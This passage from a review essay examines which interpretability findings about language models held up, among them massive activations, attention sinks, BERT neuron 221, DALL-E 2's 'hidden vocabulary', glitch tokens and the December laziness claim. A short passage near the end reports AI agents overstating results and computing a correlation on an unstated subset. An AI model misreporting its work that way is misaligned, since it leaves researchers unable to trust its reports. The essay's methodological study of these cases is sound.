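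Mao and colleagues propose that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear. The last two columns of the table give this coordinate and the required sign of its value. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. In one text of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate and absolute values below 2 at all others. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894. The block then gave the first token an activation of roughly 400.

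They also fed random vectors into the block. Massive activations appeared in the output when a vector's largest value was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742.

Their derivation needs no assumption about SiLU. Let $x$ be the value at the gating coordinate $c$, and let everything else stay fixed. As $x$ grows, $\text{SiLU}(g_{ic}\,x + \dots)$ approaches $g_{ic}\,x$ if $g_{ic}$ is positive and zero if it is negative. The other projection approaches $u_{ic}\,x$. The output is therefore again quadratic, but only some of the neurons contribute:

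$$y_k \approx x^2\sum_{i:\,g_{ic}>0} w_{ki}\,g_{ic}\,u_{ic}$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared weight in this sum, so the output is nearly a multiple of that neuron's column in the down matrix. The column's large entries are at the coordinates with massive activations. In the other five models, two or three neurons with similar columns together produce the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, these are neurons 10411 and 7890. Li and colleagues had already found neuron 7890 by looking for large weights.

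The formula describes a limit, and 8.8 isn't obviously large enough for it to apply. But for every column that Mao and colleagues list, the cosine similarity with the first token's actual output is above 0.9 in absolute value.

Their intervention supports the one-sided formula better than it supports a single switch. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. At the original value of 8.8, the token received 89%. At −7.5 and below, it received about 46%, and at −25 the massive activations were gone. If SiLU left its input unchanged, −25 should produce about as large an output as 25, because their squares are equal.

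However, the first token still received about 89% of the attention at every value of this coordinate down to −2.5, including zero and the values that ordinary tokens have. If the massive activations remain when the coordinate is zero, something else in the first token's vector can trigger them. If they disappear, the sink can occur without them. Mao and colleagues say that massive activations accompany the sink in this range, but they show this only for a value of 25. They also acknowledge that explaining some models may require several coordinates.

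### Common ground and open disputes

All four accounts agree on the basic sequence in standard models. The first token's vector is already unusual when it reaches an early feed-forward block, where a few neurons with large weights amplify it into large values in a few coordinates. The residual stream then carries those values through the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, three of the groups place the amplification in the second layer, and two of them name the same neuron.

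They agree less well on other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues name layer 7 in Qwen3 8B, as do Shi and colleagues, and both groups' lists for Qwen2.5 7B include layer 4. But Shi and colleagues name layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues name the second layer in the DeepSeek model derived from Llama 3.1 8B. The results may differ because Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100, whereas Shi and colleagues look at how much the token's vector grows from one layer to the next.

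It is also unsettled whether the trigger is a direction or a single coordinate. A coordinate is a direction that lies along one axis, so the two descriptions could be equivalent in some models. The intervention at coordinate 894 suggests the trigger in Llama 3.2 1B involves more than that coordinate.

How long massive activations stay in the residual stream may depend on the architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models in which most layers use linear attention, which omits softmax and needs less compute, and the rest use standard attention. With one standard layer for every 24 linear ones, massive activations appeared as isolated spikes just before the standard layers. As standard layers became more frequent, the spikes merged into the familiar plateau. Massive activations occurred only at tokens that served as sinks, such as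 the first token and the first full stop. They are therefore closely tied to softmax attention in these models, although the 7B experiments show that sinks can form without massive activations.

None of the accounts of trained weights explains why training produces them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the sinks come first. Because so many tokens attend to the sink, a large share of the gradient flows back to it during training, and massive activations regulate that gradient. This is plausible because RMSNorm divides by the size of the vector. If a token's vector becomes 200 times as long, the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm shrinks to 1/200. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment that weakened the gradient through the value vectors, after which massive activations shrank but sinks remained. If sinks do come first during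 training, that is the reverse of the order in a trained Llama 2 7B, where massive activations appear first and the sink follows in the next layer.

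## 2021 to 2025: findings from similar exploration that dissolved

Researchers still disagree about why training produces massive activations, but the activations appear in many models. Other findings from open-ended inspection held up less well. Later experiments had already undermined the claim that outlier features spread suddenly at 6.7 billion parameters. In the cases below, a striking pattern lost at least its original interpretation when people tried other data, reran the prompts or added a control.

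### BERT neurons and the choice of dataset

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run many texts through a model and read the ones that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with the last layer of BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the vector of its classification token and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron. In pilot experiments on a single dataset, many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. The team then tried other datasets. The table shows what the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common.

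| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test | 58,645 | begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | describe someone taking out an object |

The model was the same each time, so none of these descriptions can be the whole truth about neuron 221.

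To see whether this was typical, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset of random Wikipedia sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The sample was small, with 25 neuron sets and 29 random ones.

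They also tested random directions, each of which mixes all 768 coordinates. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for these directions, so a single neuron was no easier to interpret than a random direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The four datasets occupy separate regions, which a linear classifier can distinguish with high accuracy, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates and neuron 221 was the first. The Quora questions that activate it most might lie around (0.9, 0.8) and ask about songs, while the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most might lie around (0.9, −0.8) and begin with dates. Each list looks coherent because its sentences are neighbours, even though the neuron detects neither songs nor dates.

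They tested this by measuring how much a direction's top sentences resemble nearest neighbours in the full space. Directions with a pattern scored 0.026 and those without scored 0.010, a statistically significant difference. But both scores are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neighbourhoods may not explain everything. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

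Some meaning did carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, then counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.6% of pairs, it rose in all four datasets or fell in all four. Multiplying the datasets' separate rates, as if the datasets were unrelated, gives about 0.06%. Most of the tokens involved were very common, such as quotation marks, "can" and "is".

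This evidence refutes the idea that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. It only narrows the broader idea that directions in BERT's activations have meanings, since some of those meanings hold across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect neurons that promote a particular next token, because their effect should be the same in any context. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which is a weaker check than using four separate datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active only in certain kinds of text.

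### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, a 2022 OpenAI model that turns captions into pictures, usually produced gibberish when a picture contained text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used some of this gibberish as prompts. In one case, they asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles contained "Vicootes", which produced vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds.

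"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" (2022) concluded that the image model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary. The string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to produce birds, and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes produced bugs. A prompt in which the first string was "eating" the second sometimes produced birds eating bugs. Text from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood when used as a prompt.

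The standard for a match was loose. The caption about the farmers doesn't mention birds, so Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables. A prompt nearly always produces a picture of something, and most things can be connected to farmers, so few results would have counted against the idea.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, soon tried to repeat the results. According to IFLScience, the whale caption gave him the text "Evve waeles", which looks more like a misspelling of "whales" than a word for food. Vice reported that adding "3D render" to the bug string produced sea creatures and rocks. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, a cartoon version of the bug prompt produced grandmothers. But Hilton agreed that the bird string produced birds every time.

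A more basic objection, from a Twitter thread by Bach (2022), is that the model produces different gibberish each time, so the strings can't be its fixed words for things. Bach attributed the gibberish to the model piecing letters together too crudely to spell.

Tokenization may explain the bird string. DALL-E 2 reads captions through CLIP, another OpenAI model, whose tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. Millière (2022) noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that "Apoploe" shares the initial tokens of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. CLIP has presumably seen those tokens in captions of birds, whereas glitch tokens fail because models rarely or never saw them in training.

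Millière also invented words to test how much meaning such pieces carry. "Uccoisegeljaros", built from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced birds in DALL-E 2. Invented names in the style of Latin species names produced living things, which fits Hilton's guess that the bird string resembles a species name. But the account doesn't always predict what a model will draw, since a similar mixture, "voiscellpajaraux", produced birds in DALL-E 2 and houses in DALL-E mini, a different model with a different tokenizer. Millière presents the shared tokens as only a possible explanation of the original string. One way to test it would be to replace just those tokens and see whether the birds disappear.

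After later checks, at least one reliable phrase remained of the claimed hidden vocabulary, and it has a plausible explanation that doesn't require a private language. Daras and Dimakis had themselves reported that the bug string worked in only about half of the images and that finding robust strings took a lot of experimentation. They also conjectured that CLIP's vector for the bird string lies close to its vector for "bird", which is compatible with Millière's explanation. They considered even a few such strings a problem for security and interpretability, and Hilton's checks don't contradict that.

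### The characters attributed to " petertodd" and " Leilan"

" petertodd" is a username that became a single token in GPT-3's vocabulary, and Rumbelow and Watkins included it among their glitch tokens. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), Watkins reported that when he told davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the token "immediately!", the reply spelled out "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-I-S-F-A-I-R". Other prompts produced text about tyrants and antagonists, bleak poems and unpleasant folktales. " Leilan", another glitch token, appeared in poems about a moon goddess.

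These reports contain two different claims. One is that the tokens reliably produce strange output, which many people saw and which fits what researchers later learned about under-trained tokens. The other, which readers could easily take from the examples, is that each token stands for a stable character, one dark and one benevolent. The second claim requires the same character to appear across prompts and models, and the results varied a great deal:

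| Model | Request about " petertodd" | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | a poem | often hostile or bleak, with a smaller share that was warm or heroic |
| text-davinci-003 | a poem, in a chat format | a poem about " Leilan" or another name, on themes such as courage and beauty |
| text-davinci-003 | a haiku, in a chat format | " Leilan", " Skydragon" or the fictional robot villain Ultron |
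| davinci | a poem, in a chat format | usually no poem, only a subject such as "him" or "you" |

Watkins acknowledged this variation and suggested treating the phenomenon as a family of related ones. Even putting quotation marks around the token changed the results significantly. GPT-J has downloadable weights and the same vocabulary as GPT-3, but it doesn't seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd", so it can't easily stand in for the original models.

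The best numbers come from 2,000 runs of the chat prompt for a poem in text-davinci-003. " Leilan" appeared in 1,042 of the poems, and " Skydragon" and " Pyrrha" in about a quarter each. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, not the 6% given in the post). The substitution is therefore reproducible with that prompt in that model. A fairly ordinary partial explanation is that all three names belong to characters in Puzzle & Dragons, the mobile game behind several other glitch tokens. GPT-3 had replaced one glitch token with another before, but Watkins had never seen another glitch token turn into " petertodd", and the game doesn't explain why the replacement was one-way.

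The poems are harder to assess because the post quotes several dozen dark ones and a handful of pleasant ones, which doesn't show how common the dark tone was. If only one poem in ten were bleak, 400 poems would still contain about 40, enough to fill such a list. Watkins also published 400 unselected poems, plus files that typically hold 250 replies to a prompt, some with random tokens as controls. Raters who didn't know which token was in each prompt could compare the tone of these replies. The wording of the prompts would also need a control, since "Tell me the story of petertodd and the duck" is bound to elicit a folktale.

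Watkins argued that machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic output, but not why it caused this particular kind. The under-training account does have this gap, but the gap is not evidence that the model had learned a character.

Researchers can no longer run new experiments on the original models. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so researchers could only send it prompts, and they lost that access when OpenAI retired the models. Watkins described the end of this access in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), and in February 2024 published a dataset of " Leilan" outputs as a creative response to the phenomenon. According to the January post, OpenAI may also have trained davinci-instruct-beta further during 2023, in which case prompts sent at different times may have reached different models. Watkins also came to doubt that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT in February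 2023 because of the glitch tokens.

The claim of stable characters was never settled. The differences between models are evidence against a single character shared by all of GPT-3. One model may still have had a consistent tone, and the saved files could still be used to check how consistent it was. But nobody can now examine the token's vector in that model or change it to see whether the tone changes.

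### ChatGPT in December

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers or leaving tasks unfinished. Some suggested that it had learned from its training data that people slow down in December. On 11 December, the developer Rob Lynch reported a test of this idea in a post that Willison reproduces. Lynch gave gpt-4-turbo the same programming task under two system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's message), one giving the date as May and the other as December. Across 477 answers for each month, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%, though the post doesn't state the unit. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

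Science Times (2023) reported that Lynch wanted to know whether others could see the same effect. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce it. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* describes his objection that the answer lengths don't follow a normal distribution, and says a test suited to such data showed no significant difference. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication, probably also Arawjo's, with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089.

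This is weaker evidence against Lynch than it sounds. With 477 answers per group, a t-test usually works well enough even if the individual lengths aren't normally distributed. The replication was also small, with 80 answers per month. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so with samples that size, a real difference of 212 would reach the usual 5% significance level only slightly more than half the time.

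A bigger problem is that the original test compared two system prompts on one task, so any difference could have come from December or from any small change in the prompt. Separating these explanations would require testing several dates in each month on several tasks.

Two papers from 2026 studied how the date in a system prompt affects other models. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied only the date, trying every day of 2024 in nine models. On multiple-choice questions unrelated to time, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. But accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02 across 27 combinations of model and dataset. A given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. In Llama 3.1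 8B, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy rather than length. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, also measured length, using six models and four sets of tasks. They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026. They always took the model's most likely next token, so repeating a date gave identical answers and any difference came from the date. The table shows averages over all pairs of dates.

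| Model | Change in length | Answers with different text | Answers that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 5% | 38% | 2.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11% | 69% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 68% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 68% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 81% | 9.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 27% | 68% | 15.9% |

A 5% difference in length between two dates therefore doesn't look unusual, though the comparison is rough. Lynch compared the averages of two large groups, while these figures appear to describe changes in individual answers, which can partly cancel out in an average. Changes in accuracy did so in the same experiments, where a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong but the overall score typically changed by only about 2 percentage points.

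The time of year can matter for some models. For the Llama models, the month had the most effect on how far a date shifted the output, and January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B about five times as much as a typical date. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered most. Zahran and colleagues found that the influential dates differ between models, which doesn't fit the idea that all models picked up the same habit from how people write about December.

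No one settled whether gpt-4-turbo wrote less in December. Dates do affect what models write, but neither 2026 paper tested gpt-4-turbo or found evidence of a general winter slowdown. The complaints that started the discussion may still have been justified. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI acknowledged them at the time and said the change wasn't intentional. In February, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. Neither he nor the company named the date as the cause in these statements.

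### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{e}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{d}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d, \qquad L = \lVert\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

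Each entry $f_i$ is a feature, and the matching column of $\mathbf{W}_d$ is its direction. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given token. In this common version, a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) stated the main claim for the method in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE can have many thousands of features, too many for people to read one by one, so researchers often use language models to judge how interpretable each one is. A model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and more accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

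Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied automated interpretability metrics to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. They reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the metrics didn't separate these from trained models. The control resembles the random BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

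A feature can score highly in an untrained network because even a random embedding gives every token its own vector, which the residual stream carries from layer to layer. An SAE could therefore find a feature that is active only at " fish". The description "the word fish" would predict its activity perfectly, although the network has learned nothing about fish. The feature reflects the text and the tokenizer, and a trained model would have similar features. A high score shows that a feature has a simple description, but not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

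The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title shifts the emphasis from the autoencoders to the metrics, which is also the safer conclusion. Two models can get equal scores even if one has only features for single words and the other also has features for grammar or meaning, so the result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. But a score is no longer good evidence that a model has learned something unless it is compared with the score for a random network.

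Heap and colleagues also cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which reran the autoencoder's training. If the features change from run to run, an SAE's dictionary can't be the only correct list of what a model represents, even if each feature in it is easy to describe. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* returned to the comparison with random baselines and examined whether SAEs as a method beat them at all.

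## Which tests separated the findings that held up from those that dissolved

A random network undid one reading of autoencoder scores, and a change of dataset undid the description of BERT's neuron 221. Each check suited its own case. Six broader criteria might explain why some findings held up and others didn't:

- Measurement: a program can measure the anomaly without anyone deciding what it means.
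- Open rerun: anyone can cheaply repeat the check on downloadable weights.
- Other models: the anomaly also appears in models that other people trained.
- Removal and creation: one intervention removes the anomaly, and another creates it where it was absent.
- Prediction: the explanation correctly predicts something nobody had checked.
- Practical use: people rely on the claim in a way that would expose an error.

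The table applies them to four findings that held up and then to six claims that dissolved or never gained firm support. A dash means there is no known test.

| Claim | Measurement | Open rerun | Other models | Removal and creation | Prediction | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | yes | yes | yes | removal only | yes | partly |
| Attention sinks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
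| Massive activations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outlier features | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Outlier features spread suddenly at 6.7 billion parameters | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Neuron 221 detects one topic | no | yes | – | – | no | – |
| DALL-E 2 has a hidden vocabulary | no | no | – | – | partly | – |
| " petertodd" stands for one character | no | no | no | – | no | – |
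| ChatGPT writes less in December | yes | no | no | partly | no | – |
| Autoencoder scores show what a model learned | partly | yes | yes | no | no | – |

Two of the columns are partly circular, because the definition of holding up already includes reproduction in other models and support from interventions.

Of the remaining four tests, prediction best separates the findings that held up from those that dissolved. Land and Bartolo used OLMo's weights to predict which tokens the model would fail to repeat, and most of the failures were on their shortlist. If the first position triggers massive activations, almost any token placed there should develop them, and nearly all did. By contrast, the description of neuron 221 as a detector of questions about songs failed on the next dataset. A good explanation can still produce some wrong predictions. Miller expected that adding 1 to the softmax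 denominator would remove outliers, and it mostly didn't.

Open weights don't separate the findings that held up from those that dissolved, because three of the dissolved claims concerned models that anyone could download. They seem to matter more for how clearly a dispute is resolved. The three claims about open models got fairly clear answers, while the three about closed models ended with a plausible guess or no answer. Researchers could continue studying glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but they had no such substitute for " petertodd".

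### Data and phenomena

In the philosophy of science, *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from phenomena, which helps with the measurement criterion. A thermometer reading is data, and the melting point of lead is a phenomenon. Each reading also depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the person who reads it, so a theory of lead can explain the melting point but not the individual readings. Similarly, a heat map of one head's attention on one prompt is data, and the attention sink is a phenomenon.

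Bogen and Woodward expect a phenomenon to have stable characteristics that different procedures can detect. In 1973, for example, physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. One group used about 100 of 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs, and the other used 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward suspect an artifact if an effect appears in only one specialised body of data or changes with the details of the procedure.

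Massive activations held up across several methods. Some researchers found them by reading activations, and others found the weights behind them by searching for single weights whose removal breaks a model. Engineers noticed them through the rounding errors they caused. The interpretation of neuron 221 did not hold up, because the neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

Human judgement needs testing too. In the 1920s, laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon emit protons when alpha particles hit them. Both groups counted faint flashes on a screen through a microscope. The Cambridge group tested the observers and showed that even trained observers couldn't reliably tell proton flashes from alpha-particle flashes.

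The annotators who worked with Bolukbasi and colleagues passed a similar test against random sets of sentences, but the claim about neuron 221 still did not hold up, because the patterns came from the datasets as much as from the neurons. There is no known test of the judges for the DALL-E 2 pictures or the " petertodd" poems.

A claim backed by measurements can still be false. Claims about the length of ChatGPT's answers and about outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters both relied on automated counts, and neither held up. Olah and Jermyn compare to cargo-cult science those interpretability papers in which researchers define a metric and measure it rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property they care about. Autoencoder scores are a good example, since untrained networks can match them.

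### Why removing something isn't enough

An experiment that only removes things can miss a cause completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a tiny system. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A := X, \qquad B := X, \qquad Y := A \lor B$$

If a researcher holds either $A$ or $B$ at 0, the output still equals $X$, because the other node is enough. A researcher who removes one node at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Searching for the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour would find either $A$ or $B$, depending on where the search started. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

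Setting a node to 1 does settle which explanation is right. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which an explanation with only $B$ can't predict. The same test on $B$ rules out an explanation with only $A$, leaving the one that contains both.

Something similar probably happened with outlier features, where the Adam optimiser and the per-coordinate scale each looked irrelevant when researchers removed only that one. The problem is harder in larger networks because researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the pathways.

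Attention sinks held up in two kinds of test, one that suppressed them and one that produced them. Training new models with gates nearly eliminated sinks, and a token at position 10 became a sink once it could attend only to itself. For massive activations, extra normalisation kept the largest value below 100, and in one Llama model, random vectors triggered them when the vectors' largest value was at the right coordinate.

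Researchers have shown that glitch-token failures often disappear when the same string is spelled with other tokens, but they haven't shown that they can create the failures deliberately. The obvious way to do so is to add a token to the vocabulary and keep it out of the training text. Rana and colleagues trained models with such dummy tokens but didn't ask the models to repeat them. The omission is odd because the experiment would take little compute in a small model.

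The December claim is an exception in the other direction, since Lynch changed the date in the prompt and the answers did get shorter. But the test used only one pair of prompts, which wasn't enough to establish the cause.

### What practical use can check

If a program drops an attention sink from the cache, the model's predictions can collapse, so an engineer notices at once. Practical use also helped correct the claim about 6.7 billion parameters, because BLOOM-176B quantised well despite its size.

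However, practical success is better evidence that an anomaly exists than of why it exists. *LLM.int8()* preserved accuracy by handling large values separately, which would have worked whatever produced them. StreamingLLM likewise works whether sinks dispose of surplus attention or keep tokens distinct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against judging explanations by usefulness alone, because an empty explanation can also score well on a usefulness benchmark if nobody compares it with a control.

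Ordinary use only partly tests claims about glitch tokens. Few people need to type " SolidGoldMagikarp", so an error would surface slowly. The search for these tokens became reliable because Land and Bartolo checked it against OLMo's training data.

### The missing control

None of the six criteria asks what an analysis would find where there is nothing to find. The paper proposes a standard way to ask. Researchers make $B$ copies of the network with the learned computation scrambled, run the same analysis on each, and count how often a copy scores at least as high as the real network:

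$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network, and $T_b$ is the score for copy $b$. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Some scrambled versions take no more compute than one ordinary run of the model, so compute is rarely a good reason to skip this test.

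The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Each of three experiments used 100 randomised networks for comparison. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the randomised networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

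In the last experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. After randomised blocks, this fell to about 38% at the last layer. It stayed slightly higher with trained blocks than with randomised ones, and by the final layers the difference was well beyond chance. These results are consistent with the claim that training adds some spatial structure to what the embeddings already contain, but not with the stronger claim that the network builds a map of the world from nothing.

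A randomised network isn't always the right control. An untrained model can't reliably repeat any token, so it can't show whether glitch tokens are special. The nonsense strings that Rumbelow and Watkins used were a much better control.

Most of the claims that dissolved could have been tested from the start with an equally simple control, such as giving ChatGPT a second date in the same month or having people rate the " petertodd" poems blind. This is probably the comparison's most useful lesson, though also the easiest to draw in hindsight.

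### What exploration contributed

The tests above mostly came after the exploration, so one could argue that exploration deserves little credit. The statistician John Tukey took roughly this position. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), he separated exploratory from confirmatory data analysis because scientists often can't plan what they will think of later. He held that promising exploratory results should not count as science until later studies confirmed them.

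Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, gives exploration a larger role. He describes experiments that are not driven by a specific theory, typically from periods when researchers lack even the concepts to form one. The guidelines for such experiments include varying many parameters systematically, looking for stable rules and finding ways to represent those rules. This fits the history of attention sinks quite well. Clark and colleagues had no name for a token that receives attention regardless of its meaning, whereas later researchers had a name, a ratio to measure and many training settings to vary.

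The philosopher Jutta Schickore objects that accounts of this kind describe what exploratory researchers do without explaining what justifies their conclusions. Beauchemin and Staley reply in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that exploration is a setting with different aims and risks, rather than a separate type of experiment with its own standard of proof. In this setting, they argue, researchers both use their methods and criticise them.

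Rumbelow and Watkins criticized their own ideas while they were still exploring, by revising their hypotheses and adding a control. Daras and Dimakis were also exploring, but their loose standard for a match left little room for criticism. The two cases differed in that criticism, not in whether anyone started with a hypothesis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploration from its statistical framework, because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses. The framework applies once someone publishes the result as an explanation.

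### Hindsight and uncounted failures

The strongest objection to the table is that it starts from known outcomes. With ten cases and six criteria, it would be surprising if nothing separated the groups. The table also covers only well-known cases. Glitch tokens are well known because they held up, and the December claim because journalists wrote about it, but oddities that somebody noticed and quietly dropped are missing from both groups.

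A reader could have applied some of the criteria when each finding first appeared. The first reports on glitch tokens, attention sinks and massive activations already included simple measurements in several downloadable models, which gave a cautious reader good reason to take them seriously. But the same reader would probably have accepted the jump at 6.7 billion parameters and the autoencoder scores, so those criteria would have let some errors through. A fair test of the criteria would be to score new findings now and check in a few years which ones held up.

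Olah and Jermyn's argument about Hooke's cells is another reply, and it supports the claim that massive activations exist. It doesn't support explanations of their purpose, because a striking pattern can have several explanations. It also doesn't show how often exploration succeeds.

Judging which tests separated sound findings from unsound ones requires a count of the findings that failed. That count also affects how likely a finding that passes a test is to be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sound findings and 30% of unsound ones pass some test. If half of all findings are sound, 75% of those that pass are sound. If only a tenth of all findings are sound, the figure for the same test drops to 25%.

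*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects by rerunning their code as well as reading their reports. More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility. That is the closest available figure to a replication rate, but it can't be read as one because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, only ten of the projects started from open-ended questions, and a project passed a check only if three automated evaluations all agreed. Most of the failures were also errors in running code, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which can occur even when a finding is correct.

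A few of the problems did concern the findings. In one project, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although the circuit it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. In a third, an agent computed a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the error made the result look worse than it was.

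Other projects may eventually provide a better count of how many findings hold up. *Mechanist* (2026) had three AI systems reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, and asked human experts and two language models to score the results. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) aimed to repeat one earlier study and extend it to Llama 3.1 8B. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) offers open-source software for repeating such experiments. But published papers are a selected group, so even a perfect replication rate would leave out everything that researchers looked at and abandoned.

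*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that low costs invite researchers to try many versions of an analysis, most of which readers never see. Under its template, researchers document their pilot tests and declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which generate one. The template is for behavioural experiments, but interpretability researchers could keep the same kind of log. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can tell how many attempts it took to find the three anomalies.

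### Did they survive only because they are large?

All the findings that held up involve large effects, while the December effect was only about 5%. Effect size, rather than the quality of the methods, may have determined which findings lasted.

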